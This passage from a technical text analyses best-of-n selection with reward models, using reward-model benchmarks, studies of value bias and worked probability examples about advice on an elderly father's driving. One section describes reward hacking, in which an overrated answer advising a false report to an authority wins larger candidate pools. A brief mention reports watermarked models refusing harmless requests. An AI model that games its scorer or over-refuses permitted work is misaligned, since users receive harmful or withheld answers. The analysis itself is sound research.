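Jiang and colleagues collected enough judgements of each item to test scorers on answers people disagree about. They obtained 31,250 judgements for 50 open-ended prompts, with 25 people judging each item. Of these, 18,750 were ratings of single answers from 1 to 5, and 12,500 were comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their votes were split almost evenly among the options.

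Jiang and colleagues then compared these judgements with the outputs of six highly ranked reward models. For each model, they calculated how strongly the difference between its scores for the two answers correlated with the average human preference across the 500 answer pairs. They repeated the calculation on subsets of the pairs. One series of subsets kept the pairs that the most people had rated as similar in quality. Another kept the most disputed pairs, measured by the share of people who favoured the less popular answer, with ties counting half. A vote of 15 to 10 scores 0.4 on this measure, and the maximum is 0.5.

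The table shows four of the reward models. The last two columns each cover 325 pairs, or 65% of the total, so they include many pairs that are only moderately similar or disputed.

| Reward model | All 500 pairs | 325 most similar in quality | 325 most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
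| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Agreement with people falls in both subsets, and for two of the models it almost disappears on the disputed pairs. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reward models train mostly on examples where one answer is clearly better. That may be right, but part of the drop is probably statistical. Where people are evenly divided, the average human preference is close to zero for every pair, and much of the variation between pairs is chance variation among 25 annotators. Even a scorer that had learned the population's preferences exactly would correlate less with these averages.

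The low figures in the first column are harder to dismiss. Jiang and colleagues also scored the answers with 56 ordinary language models, using only the probability each model assigned to the answer given the prompt. These correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, so all 56 did better than five of the six reward models. GPT-4o, judging overall quality, reached 0.24. On these prompts, most of which were not about values, most of the reward models were a worse guide to people's preferences than an ordinary model's probabilities.

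Even a reward model that correlated perfectly with average preference would not be enough for value questions, because an answer that everyone finds passable can have the same average as one that half the people admire and half reject.

### Equally good answers and unequal scores

The earlier question about the colours of the rainbow comes from the Ties section of *RewardBench 2*, which tests whether a scorer keeps right answers close together and well above wrong ones. Malik and colleagues report Ties results for the leading scorers ranging from about 67 to 91 out of 100. The highest result came from LMUnit, a judge model built on Llama 3.1 70B. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the benchmark overall, got 81, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as a judge, got 67.

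Training data seems to matter a lot. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, the best model scored 62 with one preference dataset, 56 with another and 88 with both. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, combining the datasets helped much less, raising the score from about 70 to 76. A developer who wants a reward model to score good answers evenly has to test the finished model, because the result is hard to predict from either the data or the base model.

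A scorer can pass the Ties test and still do little to protect variety. Suppose it gives "red" 5.01, the other six colours 5.00 and every wrong answer less than 4. Its Ties result would be perfect, but best-of-n would return "red" from every pool that contained it, because the highest score wins, however small the lead. A selection rule has to ignore such small gaps to preserve the variety that a good Ties result makes possible.

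A good result on Ties is also weak evidence of how a reward model handles contested answers. The reward model QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 83 on Ties, but its correlation with people's preferences in the Jiang data was 0.05, the lowest of the six. Nobody disputes the colours of the rainbow, so a reward model can learn that they are equally correct without learning which advice people find acceptable. Malik and colleagues deliberately kept debatable material out of their benchmark and dropped the whole category of subjective matters from its safety section. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but they don't show how the same models would treat A, B and C.

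### Freedom, love and the base model

Before developers turn a language model into a reward model, it has already been trained on far more text than any preference dataset contains. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* whether that earlier training still affects the reward model's scores.

Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. The prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They made 27 positive prompts by combining three adjectives, three endings such as "of all time" and three ways of asking for a single word, then made 27 matching prompts that asked for the worst thing. Because the answers were single words, they could score long lists of them directly, without a generator.

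The researchers grouped the words using a dictionary that psychologists had built around two broad dimensions of value: agency, which covers individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which covers relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. On the negative prompts, the pattern reversed. The reversal matters because a model that gave certain words high scores whatever the prompt would have ranked them high both times.

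The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 on Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. By convention, this is a small to medium effect. If the values in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families overlap a great deal and differ in degree. Among the ten highest-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. "Love" and related words scored high in both families, but "freedom" reached the top ten only with Llama.

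A second dictionary, built on five moral foundations, gave less consistent results. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care reversed as expected on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may come more from a general tendency to score certain words highly than from a difference in values.

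Ten reward models are also not ten independent cases. Several share a developer, and three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while the Llama-based ones have 3 or 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the underlying language models. They found it in the word probabilities of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, both in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in the pretrained versions. For the instruction-tuned models, they also calculated for each word

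½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. The first factor keeps words that neither model would produce from dominating the comparison. On the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" had a higher value than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, covering sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size.

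The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings, so only the base model differed. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed. In further runs, they used between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data helped, and roughly 100,000 comparisons or more seemed necessary to counteract the difference between Llama and Gemma. That is well above the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues released for summarisation.

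This threshold may not carry over to other models or other values. In an exploratory run, reward models built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and the gap between them and the other two families persisted at 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's training method is designed to preserve some of the base model's behaviour, which could explain the difference. A smaller gap between two families also doesn't mean that either matches its users' values.

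The tendency found in one-word answers may not carry over to advice for a worried daughter. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens, which is still shorter than most sentences. If the tendency does carry over, best-of-n could greatly enlarge it. Suppose that switching to another base model adds a hypothetical 0.25 to the score of C, the answer that rests on the father's freedom. C would then score 0.95 and B 0.9. The predicted share of labellers preferring C to B would rise only from 45% to 51%. But with four candidates, the probability that the user receives C would rise from 0.2% to 48%, because C would now win every pool in which it appeared.

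Malik and colleagues also scored answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They found that reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. This doesn't change the ranking if all candidates come from one generator and get the same bonus, but it could if they come from several. A developer who mixes generators to make the pool more varied could then find that the scorer keeps selecting answers from one of them.

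### One scorer, many cultures

Both the base model and the labellers shape a scorer's values. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark that tests how well scorers fit people in different places. It covers ten cultures, each identified with a language, and four domains: everyday knowledge, values, safety and language use. Each of its 8,576 test items has one culturally appropriate answer and three inappropriate ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. The value questions come from the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries. Zhang and colleagues used language models to produce the answers, giving them background material from the right culture for the appropriate answer and mismatched material for the others.

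Qwen3-235B, acting as a judge, was the best scorer, averaging 76.5%. Judges took seven of the top ten places, and the best scalar model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, came fifth with 73.0%. Scores were generally higher and more even for languages with plentiful training text, with some exceptions. The leading judge scored 83.4% for German but 71.5% for English, and 69.9% for Arabic. Safety was the easiest domain and values the hardest, and the leading scorers were noticeably less consistent across cultures on values. A scorer that reliably rejects toxic text may therefore still judge poorly what families in a given country consider proper treatment of an ageing parent.

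Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models select answers in a generate-and-rerank system. Language models wrote 16 candidates for each prompt in three multilingual test sets, and each of 20 reward models selected the one it scored highest. The reward models that ranked high on the cultural benchmark tended to select better answers. A general benchmark translated into many languages predicted the results only weakly, so a developer who chose a reward model on general ability could easily pick one that handles culture badly. GPT-4o graded the answers in two of the three test sets and had also helped to build the cultural benchmark, which may have somewhat strengthened the relationship between benchmark rank and answer quality.

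Zhang and colleagues taught judges to write out cultural criteria before giving a verdict, and a small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 62.6% to 78.8%. Most of that gain probably came from the training data, since a judge they trained on the same examples with an existing method reached 75.5%.

A scorer does better on this benchmark when it more often picks the answer designated as right for each culture. But people in the same country answer the World Values Survey differently, and the benchmark allows only one right answer per item. A perfect scorer could replace a single worldwide standard with ten local ones, but best-of-n would still select answers by the local standard for people who reject it.

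## Picking the highest-scoring candidate

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring candidate in the pool, so a user receives a low-scoring answer whenever the pool contains nothing better. How often this happens depends on n, the generator's probability of producing each answer, and how the answers rank by score. The father's case gives the probabilities and the ranking, so we can calculate exactly how often users would receive each answer for any n.

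### The probability of each answer

Take some answer y. Write F(y) for the probability that one sample from the generator scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) for the probability that it scores strictly lower. The draws are independent, so all n candidates score no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ. Some of those pools contain only candidates that score strictly lower than y, and they have probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. Subtracting them leaves the pools whose best score is exactly y's:

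P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

Beirami and colleagues prove this assuming that no two answers have the same score. If several texts tie, the formula gives the probability that any one of them is selected, and choosing at random among the tied candidates splits that probability in proportion to how likely the generator is to produce each text. Each kind of answer in the father's case can therefore stand for a group of wordings with the same score.

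The order of the scores, from the bottom, is D (the false report), C (leave it to him), A (take the keys) and B (the driving test). For A, F is 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.70 and F⁻ is 0.20. Best-of-4 returns A with probability 0.70⁴ − 0.20⁴ = 0.24. The same sum for every kind gives:

| n | A | B | C | D | Effective number | Run-to-run agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 3.13 | 0.37 |
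| 2 | 45% | 51% | 3.75% | 0.25% | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 24% | 76% | 0.16% | 0.0006% | 1.75 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 5.8% | 94% | 0.0003% | almost 0 | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.3% | 99.7% | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Sampling two candidates reduces the frequency of the false report from one answer in 20 to one in 400, and sampling four reduces it to one in 160,000. Further candidates bring almost no gain in acceptability. Going from 4 candidates to 16 only means that B is selected more often in place of A, and both are acceptable. C, which is also acceptable, is almost never selected by n = 4.

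Best-of-n ignores the size of a lead, so the table would be the same if B led A by 0.001 instead of 0.1. It discards an acceptable answer that scores slightly lower as reliably as it discards a bad one, which reduces variety. A developer who looked only at the average score would hardly notice this loss, since replacing every A with a B raises the score by just 0.1.

The output is still random for any finite n, even though the selector follows a fixed rule. If two sisters each ask a best-of-4 system the question about their father, they get different kinds of advice 37% of the time, and neither can tell that her answer depended on which four candidates the generator happened to draw. Returning B in at least 99% of runs takes 13 candidates, or 459 if the generator gives B a probability of only 0.01.

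### When selection adds variety, and when it removes less

Drawing more candidates can also increase variety. Suppose another generator returns A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, with the same scores. Its effective number of answers is 1.4. Best-of-4 returns B 34% of the time, which raises the effective number to 1.9, and best-of-7 comes close to an even split. Variety falls with larger n, and the effective number is down to 1.6 at n = 16. For a generator as repetitive as some of those in the one-word census, choosing among a few candidates could make the answers more varied, provided the scorer rates another answer above the usual one.

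Beirami and colleagues give a more extreme numerical example, in which one of five answers has the highest score but a probability of only 0.0001, and the other four are equally likely. At n = 100, the system almost always returns the second-best answer. It begins to switch to the best answer at several thousand candidates, returns the two about equally often over a range of larger n, and then settles on the best. So even when repeated runs nearly always agree at one value of n, a different answer may win at a larger one.

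Scores that vary with wording also slow the loss of variety. Suppose two acceptable answers are equally common and their average scores differ by 0.1, but the scores of individual phrasings are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Best-of-4 then returns the answer with the higher average about 55% of the time, and best-of-16 about 59%. If wording didn't affect the scores, best-of-4 would return it 94% of the time. This is a poor way to keep variety, because the choice between two moral positions then depends largely on phrasing. It would also sometimes let a well-phrased false report beat a clumsily phrased alternative.

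Ties have a larger effect. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives the example of four candidates with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets an average quality of 0.74 instead of 0.90. A judge can agree well with the true ratings over many prompts and still fail this way, because best-of-n uses only the differences within one prompt. The tie lowers quality in this example because one answer is better than the others. By contrast, the coarse judge that scores A, B and C equally would raise best-of-4's effective number from 1.75 to 2.7 and keep D just as rare. Whether a scorer should separate its top candidates depends on whether they differ in quality or only in values.

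### How far selection moves the answers

The KL divergence of best-of-n has a well-known formula, and the quickest way to it is to replace each answer's score with its rank, u, the share of the generator's output that scores lower. If no single text is at all probable, the rank of a random sample is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The highest of n such ranks has density n uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of ln u under that density is −1/n. Hence

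KL = average of ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) = ln n + (n − 1) × (−1/n) = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Starting with Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarisation, researchers treated this as an equality. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, because real generators give some answers substantial probability.

Their simplest example has two equally likely answers, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the worse one with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The true divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy of the resulting split between the two answers, so it can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 4 the true divergence is 0.46 and the formula gives 0.64; at n = 64 the values are 0.69 and 3.17. The formula keeps growing because it assumes there is always a better text to find, but here more samples can't improve the result once the better answer has been drawn.

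The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely text is far below 1. Replies of several paragraphs usually meet this condition for moderate n, because any one text is extremely improbable. The error is large when n times the probability of the top-scoring text is well above 1, and grows roughly as the logarithm of that product. In tests with the model Gemma 9B, the formula was already loose at around n = 20 for the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

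Beirami and colleagues also give a tighter bound for such cases. With ε for the generator's probability of the top-scoring answer, the divergence is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n − 1) ln(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n] + (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) × ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε]

For the father, ε is 0.3. At n = 16 the bound is 1.185, close to the true value of 1.180, while the old formula gives 1.84. A developer seldom knows what the top-scoring answer is, so the practical version of the bound uses the probability of whichever answer the system returned. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the average of this estimate is still an upper bound. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

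The win rate has a bound too. Imagine drawing n + 1 samples, n for the best-of-n system and one for the plain generator. Each sample is equally likely to be the best of them all, so the system wins with probability n/(n + 1). Ties pull the true figure below that. The father's case compares with both bounds as follows:

| n | KL (nats) | KL bound | Win rate | Win-rate bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
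| 2 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 1.18 | 1.84 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

However large n becomes, the win rate cannot pass 0.85, because the plain generator says B 30% of the time and those comparisons are ties. These are also wins by the scorer's own ranking. For n = 64 the bound is 98.5%, but people preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to its unselected ones only 68% of the time. The bound limits how well the system can do on its own scorer and promises nothing about the people who read the answers. (What happens when a larger n makes the two diverge belongs to the next section.)

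Beirami and colleagues see their results as favorable to best-of-n. It diverges less from the generator than people had thought, and in their examples its win rate is close to the highest possible for that divergence. They suggest that the guarantee could help compliance teams keep a system close to a safe generator. That seems right for safety, but a small divergence doesn't mean that the answers stay varied. In the two-answer example, the system ends up returning the same answer every time, even though the divergence is only 0.69 nats.

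Experiments on training support the same conclusion. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained summarisation models by reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. A stronger penalty made answers to a single prompt less varied, although they had expected it to restore some of the variety that training had removed.

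Part of the divergence also comes from wording. Suppose each kind of answer for the father has a great many wordings, each with its own score, and every wording of B outscores every wording of A, and so on down the order. The divergence between full texts is then close to the formula's value. At n = 4 it is 0.64 nats, of which 0.52 comes from the change in the kinds of answer and 0.11 from the choice among phrasings. At n = 64 it is 3.17 nats, of which only 1.20 comes from the change in the kinds of answer. By then the system recommends the driving test almost every time, so more candidates only help it find a higher-scoring phrasing.

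### What experiments have measured

These calculations describe an invented case with four tidy kinds of answer. Measurements of real systems are scarce, and most of them count words.

The most direct example comes from a study of watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in generated text so that software can recognise it later. Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) found in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* that watermarks made some models less safe and others too ready to refuse harmless requests. Their remedy was best-of-n with two to four candidates. One of the two watermarks they studied, the Gumbel scheme, always produces the same text for a given prompt and secret key, so all the candidates would be identical. They had to restore some randomness to get different candidates.

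They then compared type-token ratios with and without best-of-2 to check whether selection had reduced variety. This ratio is the number of different words in a body of text divided by the total number of words.

For Llama-3.1-8B, selection raised the ratio from 0.1000 to 0.1034 with the Gumbel watermark and from 0.1025 to 0.1056 with the KGW watermark. For Phi-3-mini, it lowered the ratio from 0.1201 to 0.1132 with Gumbel and from 0.1230 to 0.1184 with KGW. Verma and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic loss, which is fair because the four differences are small and go in both directions. They accept that selection by definition reduces variety among answers to a single prompt, but argue that users experience the richness of the whole collection of answers.

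A type-token ratio can show whether a system has started reusing the same vocabulary across prompts. It also falls as texts get longer, because common words recur. Like other word-based measures, it cannot distinguish one piece of advice from another. "Take his keys away" and "Never take his keys" are opposite recommendations, but together they score only 0.63, while two phrasings of the same advice can score 1.0. If best-of-n gave everyone with an elderly father the same recommendation, the ratio for a collection of prompts on many subjects would hardly change.

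The choice of n = 2 also matters. In the father's case, two candidates reduce the effective number of answers only from 3.1 to 2.3, a change that a word count over a whole dataset would probably miss. Variety across the whole dataset may reflect the experience of people who bring the system many unrelated tasks. But when thousands of families ask about an elderly driver, the relevant measure is how much the answers to that one question differ.

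Kirk and colleagues tested a larger n, drawing 16 summaries of each Reddit post from a fine-tuned LLaMA 7B model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Across different posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as the model's plain samples, both in short word sequences and in embedding similarity. A third measure, which used a language model to look for contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference between any of the systems. Models trained by reinforcement learning on the same reward model were slightly less varied across posts than plain sampling, so the reward model alone cannot explain that loss of variety.

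This is better evidence than a vocabulary count, but summaries of different posts should differ whatever the selection rule. Kirk and colleagues' main comparison of answers to a single prompt covers the fine-tuned and reinforcement-learning models but not best-of-16. They used 16 outputs for each of 500 posts, or 8,000 texts per model. Including best-of-16 would have required 128,000 texts, because each of its outputs is chosen from 16 candidates.

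Better measures exist for a single prompt. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows models through the stages of training and includes prompts on value pluralism. One of its measures is the Vendi score, an effective number that counts similar answers as partly the same. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, come closer to counting ideas. They generate 64 responses to each prompt, discard those that are low-quality or too close to the model's usual output, and count how many of the rest differ in meaning. Their method, which trains a second model to write a short text that steers the generator, averaged 22.8 such responses per prompt. Two methods that trained the generator directly averaged 16.4 and 7.6. These results compare generators without a best-of-n step.

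Nobody seems to have published a count of this kind for best-of-n at larger n. The father's case suggests what one might find. Among 64 plain samples, all three acceptable kinds would almost certainly appear. Among 64 answers from a best-of-4 system, the expected number of kinds is 2.1, because C would appear in only about one set in ten. With best-of-16 it is 1.2. Real scorers react to wording and real answers don't fall into four kinds, so the true decline could be much slower. The experiment would need 1,024 candidates per prompt for best-of-16, which is feasible for a few dozen questions about values.

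### The cost of drawing n answers

In use, a best-of-16 system that returns 500-token replies generates 8,000 tokens per reply and discards 7,500 of them. Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2023 that developers generally avoided the method because of this extra computation, but it has since become common for demanding tasks.

Waiting time rises more slowly than the number of tokens because a server can generate the candidates in parallel. Verma and colleagues note that the candidates share one prompt, so the server can process it once and reuse the stored result. The reward model adds one pass over each finished answer, which takes little time compared with generating it. But the system cannot choose until the longest candidate is complete, and on a busy server some candidates must wait for capacity.

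The benefit of adding candidates grows much more slowly than the number of tokens generated. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain from selecting among n candidates grows roughly with √(ln n). Going from 4 candidates to 16 multiplies √(ln n) by about 1.4 and the number of tokens by 4. Verma and colleagues found that the square-root relationship matched the scores of Llama-3.1-8B's watermarked answers fairly well. In their tests, two to four candidates were usually enough to restore the truthfulness and safety lost to watermarking. For questions about values, a small n also looks attractive because it preserves more of the variety in the answers.

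One way to save tokens is to abandon weak candidates before they are complete. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes two methods that do this. Speculative Rejection scores the unfinished texts and stops generating the low-scoring ones. ST-BoN compares the model's internal states early in each candidate and keeps the candidate that agrees most with the others. Both methods could affect which values the selected answer expresses. Speculative Rejection might cut off an answer that defends the father's independence only in its last paragraph. ST-BoN selects for agreement within the pool, so it would probably favour "take the keys", the generator's most common answer, regardless of how a reward model would score it.

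Another way is to let n depend on the prompt. Jacobson and colleagues draw a first batch, look at its best score and at how long the batch took, and then decide whether to draw a second. To make scores comparable between prompts, they convert each one into its rank u among the answers that the generator would give to that prompt. The system cannot know this rank exactly, so a regression fitted on other prompts estimates it. If the best rank so far is u, a second batch of m candidates is expected to raise it by

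(1 − u) − (1 − uᵐ⁺¹)/(m + 1)

With m = 4, the expected gain is 0.066 if u is 0.80, but only 0.005 if u is 0.95. The system draws the second batch if the gain is worth more than the extra generations and the predicted wait. A slow first batch suggests the server is busy and the next batch will be slow too, so the system requires a lower best score to continue than it otherwise would. In simulations on a benchmark of human preferences, the method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with less generation and waiting combined. The savings were larger when waiting times varied a lot. Jacobson and colleagues simulated these times and haven't tested the method on a live service.

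Adaptive drawing reduces the compute that selection needs, so selection can remove more variety with the same compute. Suppose a simplified system for the father's case draws four candidates, stops if one of them is B, and otherwise draws four more. It needs 4.96 candidates on average and returns B 94% of the time, the same as best-of-8. Ordinary best-of-5 uses about as many candidates but returns B 83% of the time.

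Tying n to the server's speed also makes the answer depend on how busy the server is, which has nothing to do with the question. If the simplified system skipped its second batch whenever the server was busy, a daughter would get the advice about the driving test 76% of the time at a busy hour and 94% of the time at a quiet one.

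## What goes wrong as the number of candidates grows

In the calculations so far, the scorer always gave the false report (D) a low score, so drawing more candidates made it less likely to be returned. But real scorers make mistakes. An answer can have the highest score in its pool because it is good or because the scorer has overrated it, and a larger pool is more likely to contain an overrated answer. Past some number of candidates, the returned answer's score may keep rising while its true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

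### One false report in ten

Suppose the scorer misjudges one D in ten. Perhaps some versions describe the report to the authority in such a responsible tone that the scorer gives them 1.0, more than it gives any B. The other nine keep their score of 0.1. The overrated reports make up 0.5% of the generator's output, and best-of-n returns one whenever the pool contains one. Adding the rare pools that consist only of correctly scored Ds gives

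P(D) = 1 − 0.995ⁿ + 0.045ⁿ

| n | D returned | Average score | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.0% | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 7.7% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 64 | 27% | 0.93 | 0.68 |
| 256 | 72% | 0.97 | 0.32 |

The last column counts every D as 0.1. Choosing between two candidates removes most of the false reports, but their share rises again from three candidates onwards. With 11 or more, the system recommends lying to an authority more often than the generator does on its own.

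The scorer misjudges one answer in 200 at every n from 2 to 256, and a developer who checked its scores on 100 random answers would have a 61% chance of finding no mistake. But best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as common as it is in the generator's output, and it comes close to that limit for a rare answer with the top score while n is small. A developer who watched only the average score would see steady improvement down the table.

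An imperfect scorer doesn't always cause a decline. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. The best of 16 candidates then scores 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the average, and half of that lead is error. The other half is real, and it continues to grow with n. True quality falls only if errors outnumber good answers among the very highest scores, as they do in the table. (A systematic bias, such as a base model's leaning towards "freedom", is a different problem, because it can affect the choice between two ordinary answers.)

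In practice, accuracy can fall as the number of candidates, n, grows. Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers from each of three small generators to each of 1,319 GSM8K problems and selected among them with OASST, an open reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. As n grew, the average score of the selected answer rose, but accuracy peaked and then fell. Noisy training labels can have the same effect. In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues. Best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates in that experiment when a quarter of the preference labels were noise, which is about how often real annotators disagree.

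### Coverage and regret

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how well any selection rule could do with a scorer of a given accuracy. It measures performance by regret, the average true quality of some good comparison system minus that of the system in use. The scorer's error, ε², is the average squared difference between score and true quality over the generator's samples. In the father's case, ε² is 0.005 × 0.9² = 0.00405, so ε is about 0.064, which looks small on a scale from 0 to 1.

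Their answer also depends on coverage, which is how much probability the generator gives to the answers one would want returned. With q for the comparison system's distribution and p for the generator's, they use the coefficient

C = Σ q(y) × q(y) / p(y)

A larger coefficient means worse coverage. The coefficient is 1/0.3 = 3.3 for a system that always returns B. It is 1.3 for one that returns A, B and C equally often, because that system stays closer to what the generator already does. It is 1,000 for a system that always returns an answer the generator writes once in a thousand samples.

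By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the scorer's average error on the answers returned by a system with coefficient C is at most √(C × ε²). A system that returned only the overrated reports would reach this limit exactly. Its coefficient would be 1/0.005 = 200, and √(200 × 0.00405) = 0.9, the full amount by which the scorer overrates those reports. A scorer with a low average error can therefore still have a very large error on rare answers.

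Huang and colleagues prove that this sets a floor under regret. For any selection rule, and any coefficient of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ × √(C × ε²)

With the ε² above, the floor is 0.064 at C = 16 and 0.16 at C = 100. More computation cannot lower it, because the selection rule has no access to true quality. But this is a worst-case result, and many scorers with the same average error would do less damage.

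Best-of-n doesn't always reach this floor, even with the best choice of n. For scores between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues bound its regret by

C × ln(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

The first term falls with n, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison system's. The second rises with n, because selection reaches rarer answers, where the scorer may be badly wrong. With the best choice of n, regret shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3) instead of ε. If ε is 0.001, the regret is 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which no n does better.

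However, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n close to the floor if the comparison system never makes any single answer vastly more likely than the generator does. Tasks whose answers are either right or wrong tend to meet this condition, which may be why best-of-n does so well on them.

### A pessimistic selection rule

In best-of-n, the number of candidates determines both how many good answers the pool is likely to hold and how strongly selection favours the scorer's mistakes. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that uses n for the first and a separate number, β, for the second. It works as follows:

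1. Draw n candidates and score them.
2. Find the cutoff λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over these candidates equals β.
3. Take candidates one at a time and accept each with probability max(0, score − λ) / (S − λ), where S is the highest possible score. (The algorithm as written draws a fresh batch for this step, but in their experiments the researchers reused the first one.)
4. Return the first candidate accepted. If all n fail, return one further plain sample.

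For the father, β = 0.2 gives a cutoff of 0.607 in a large pool. The rule accepts a C with probability 0.24, an A with 0.49 and a B with 0.75. It always accepts an overrated false report and never accepts a correctly scored D. Users receive A 48% of the time, B 44%, C 7% and an overrated report 1%. Drawing more candidates doesn't change these shares. An answer's share grows only in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, so overrated reports become about twice as common as in the generator's output, compared with 145 times as common under best-of-256.

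The effective number of answers is 2.6, slightly above the 2.4 of best-of-2 with the same faulty scorer. But the average true score is 0.83, below the 0.865 of best-of-6, the highest that best-of-n reaches here. The results also depend a good deal on β. At β = 0.01, the rule behaves more like best-of-n, and 6.6% of users receive the false report.

With the right β, the algorithm reaches the floor up to a constant factor, and its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. Finding that β requires knowing C and ε, which a developer seldom does. Huang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, on mathematics and chemistry questions from the exam benchmark MMLU, and on the harder problems of MATH. With OASST as the scorer on GSM8K, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy held up. For the generator Phi-3-Mini, the changes in GSM8K accuracy relative to plain sampling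 were:

| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Each figure has an uncertainty of about one point, so only the OASST row shows a clear difference. Even at 8,192 candidates, best-of-n with the two best scorers was still far better than plain sampling. The comparison also favoured the new rule, because the researchers chose the best β for each case but fixed n at a deliberately large value. In these results, improving the reward model helps more than changing the selection rule.

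### Average quality or win rate

Block also wrote the second paper, with Sriraman, and it is more favorable to best-of-n. They judge a system by its win rate against plain samples instead of its average quality. They measure the scorer's error by how often it misranks two of the generator's samples. A pair counts as half an error if the scorer or the true ranking has a tie and the other doesn't. In the father's case, this pairwise error is just under 1%.

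Under these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n has the best possible guarantee, up to a logarithmic factor, among rules that use only samples and scores. Its win rate falls short of the comparison system's by at most about n times the pairwise error, plus a term for poor coverage. The first term grows with n, so too many candidates still do harm. The father's system has its highest win rate against plain samples, 0.80, at n = 10. The rate falls to 0.62 at n = 64 and 0.25 at n = 256.

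The best value of n for the father's system therefore depends on the measure. Two candidates give the fewest false reports, six give the highest average true score, and ten give the highest win rate. At n = 10, 4.9% of users receive the false report, almost as many as without selection.

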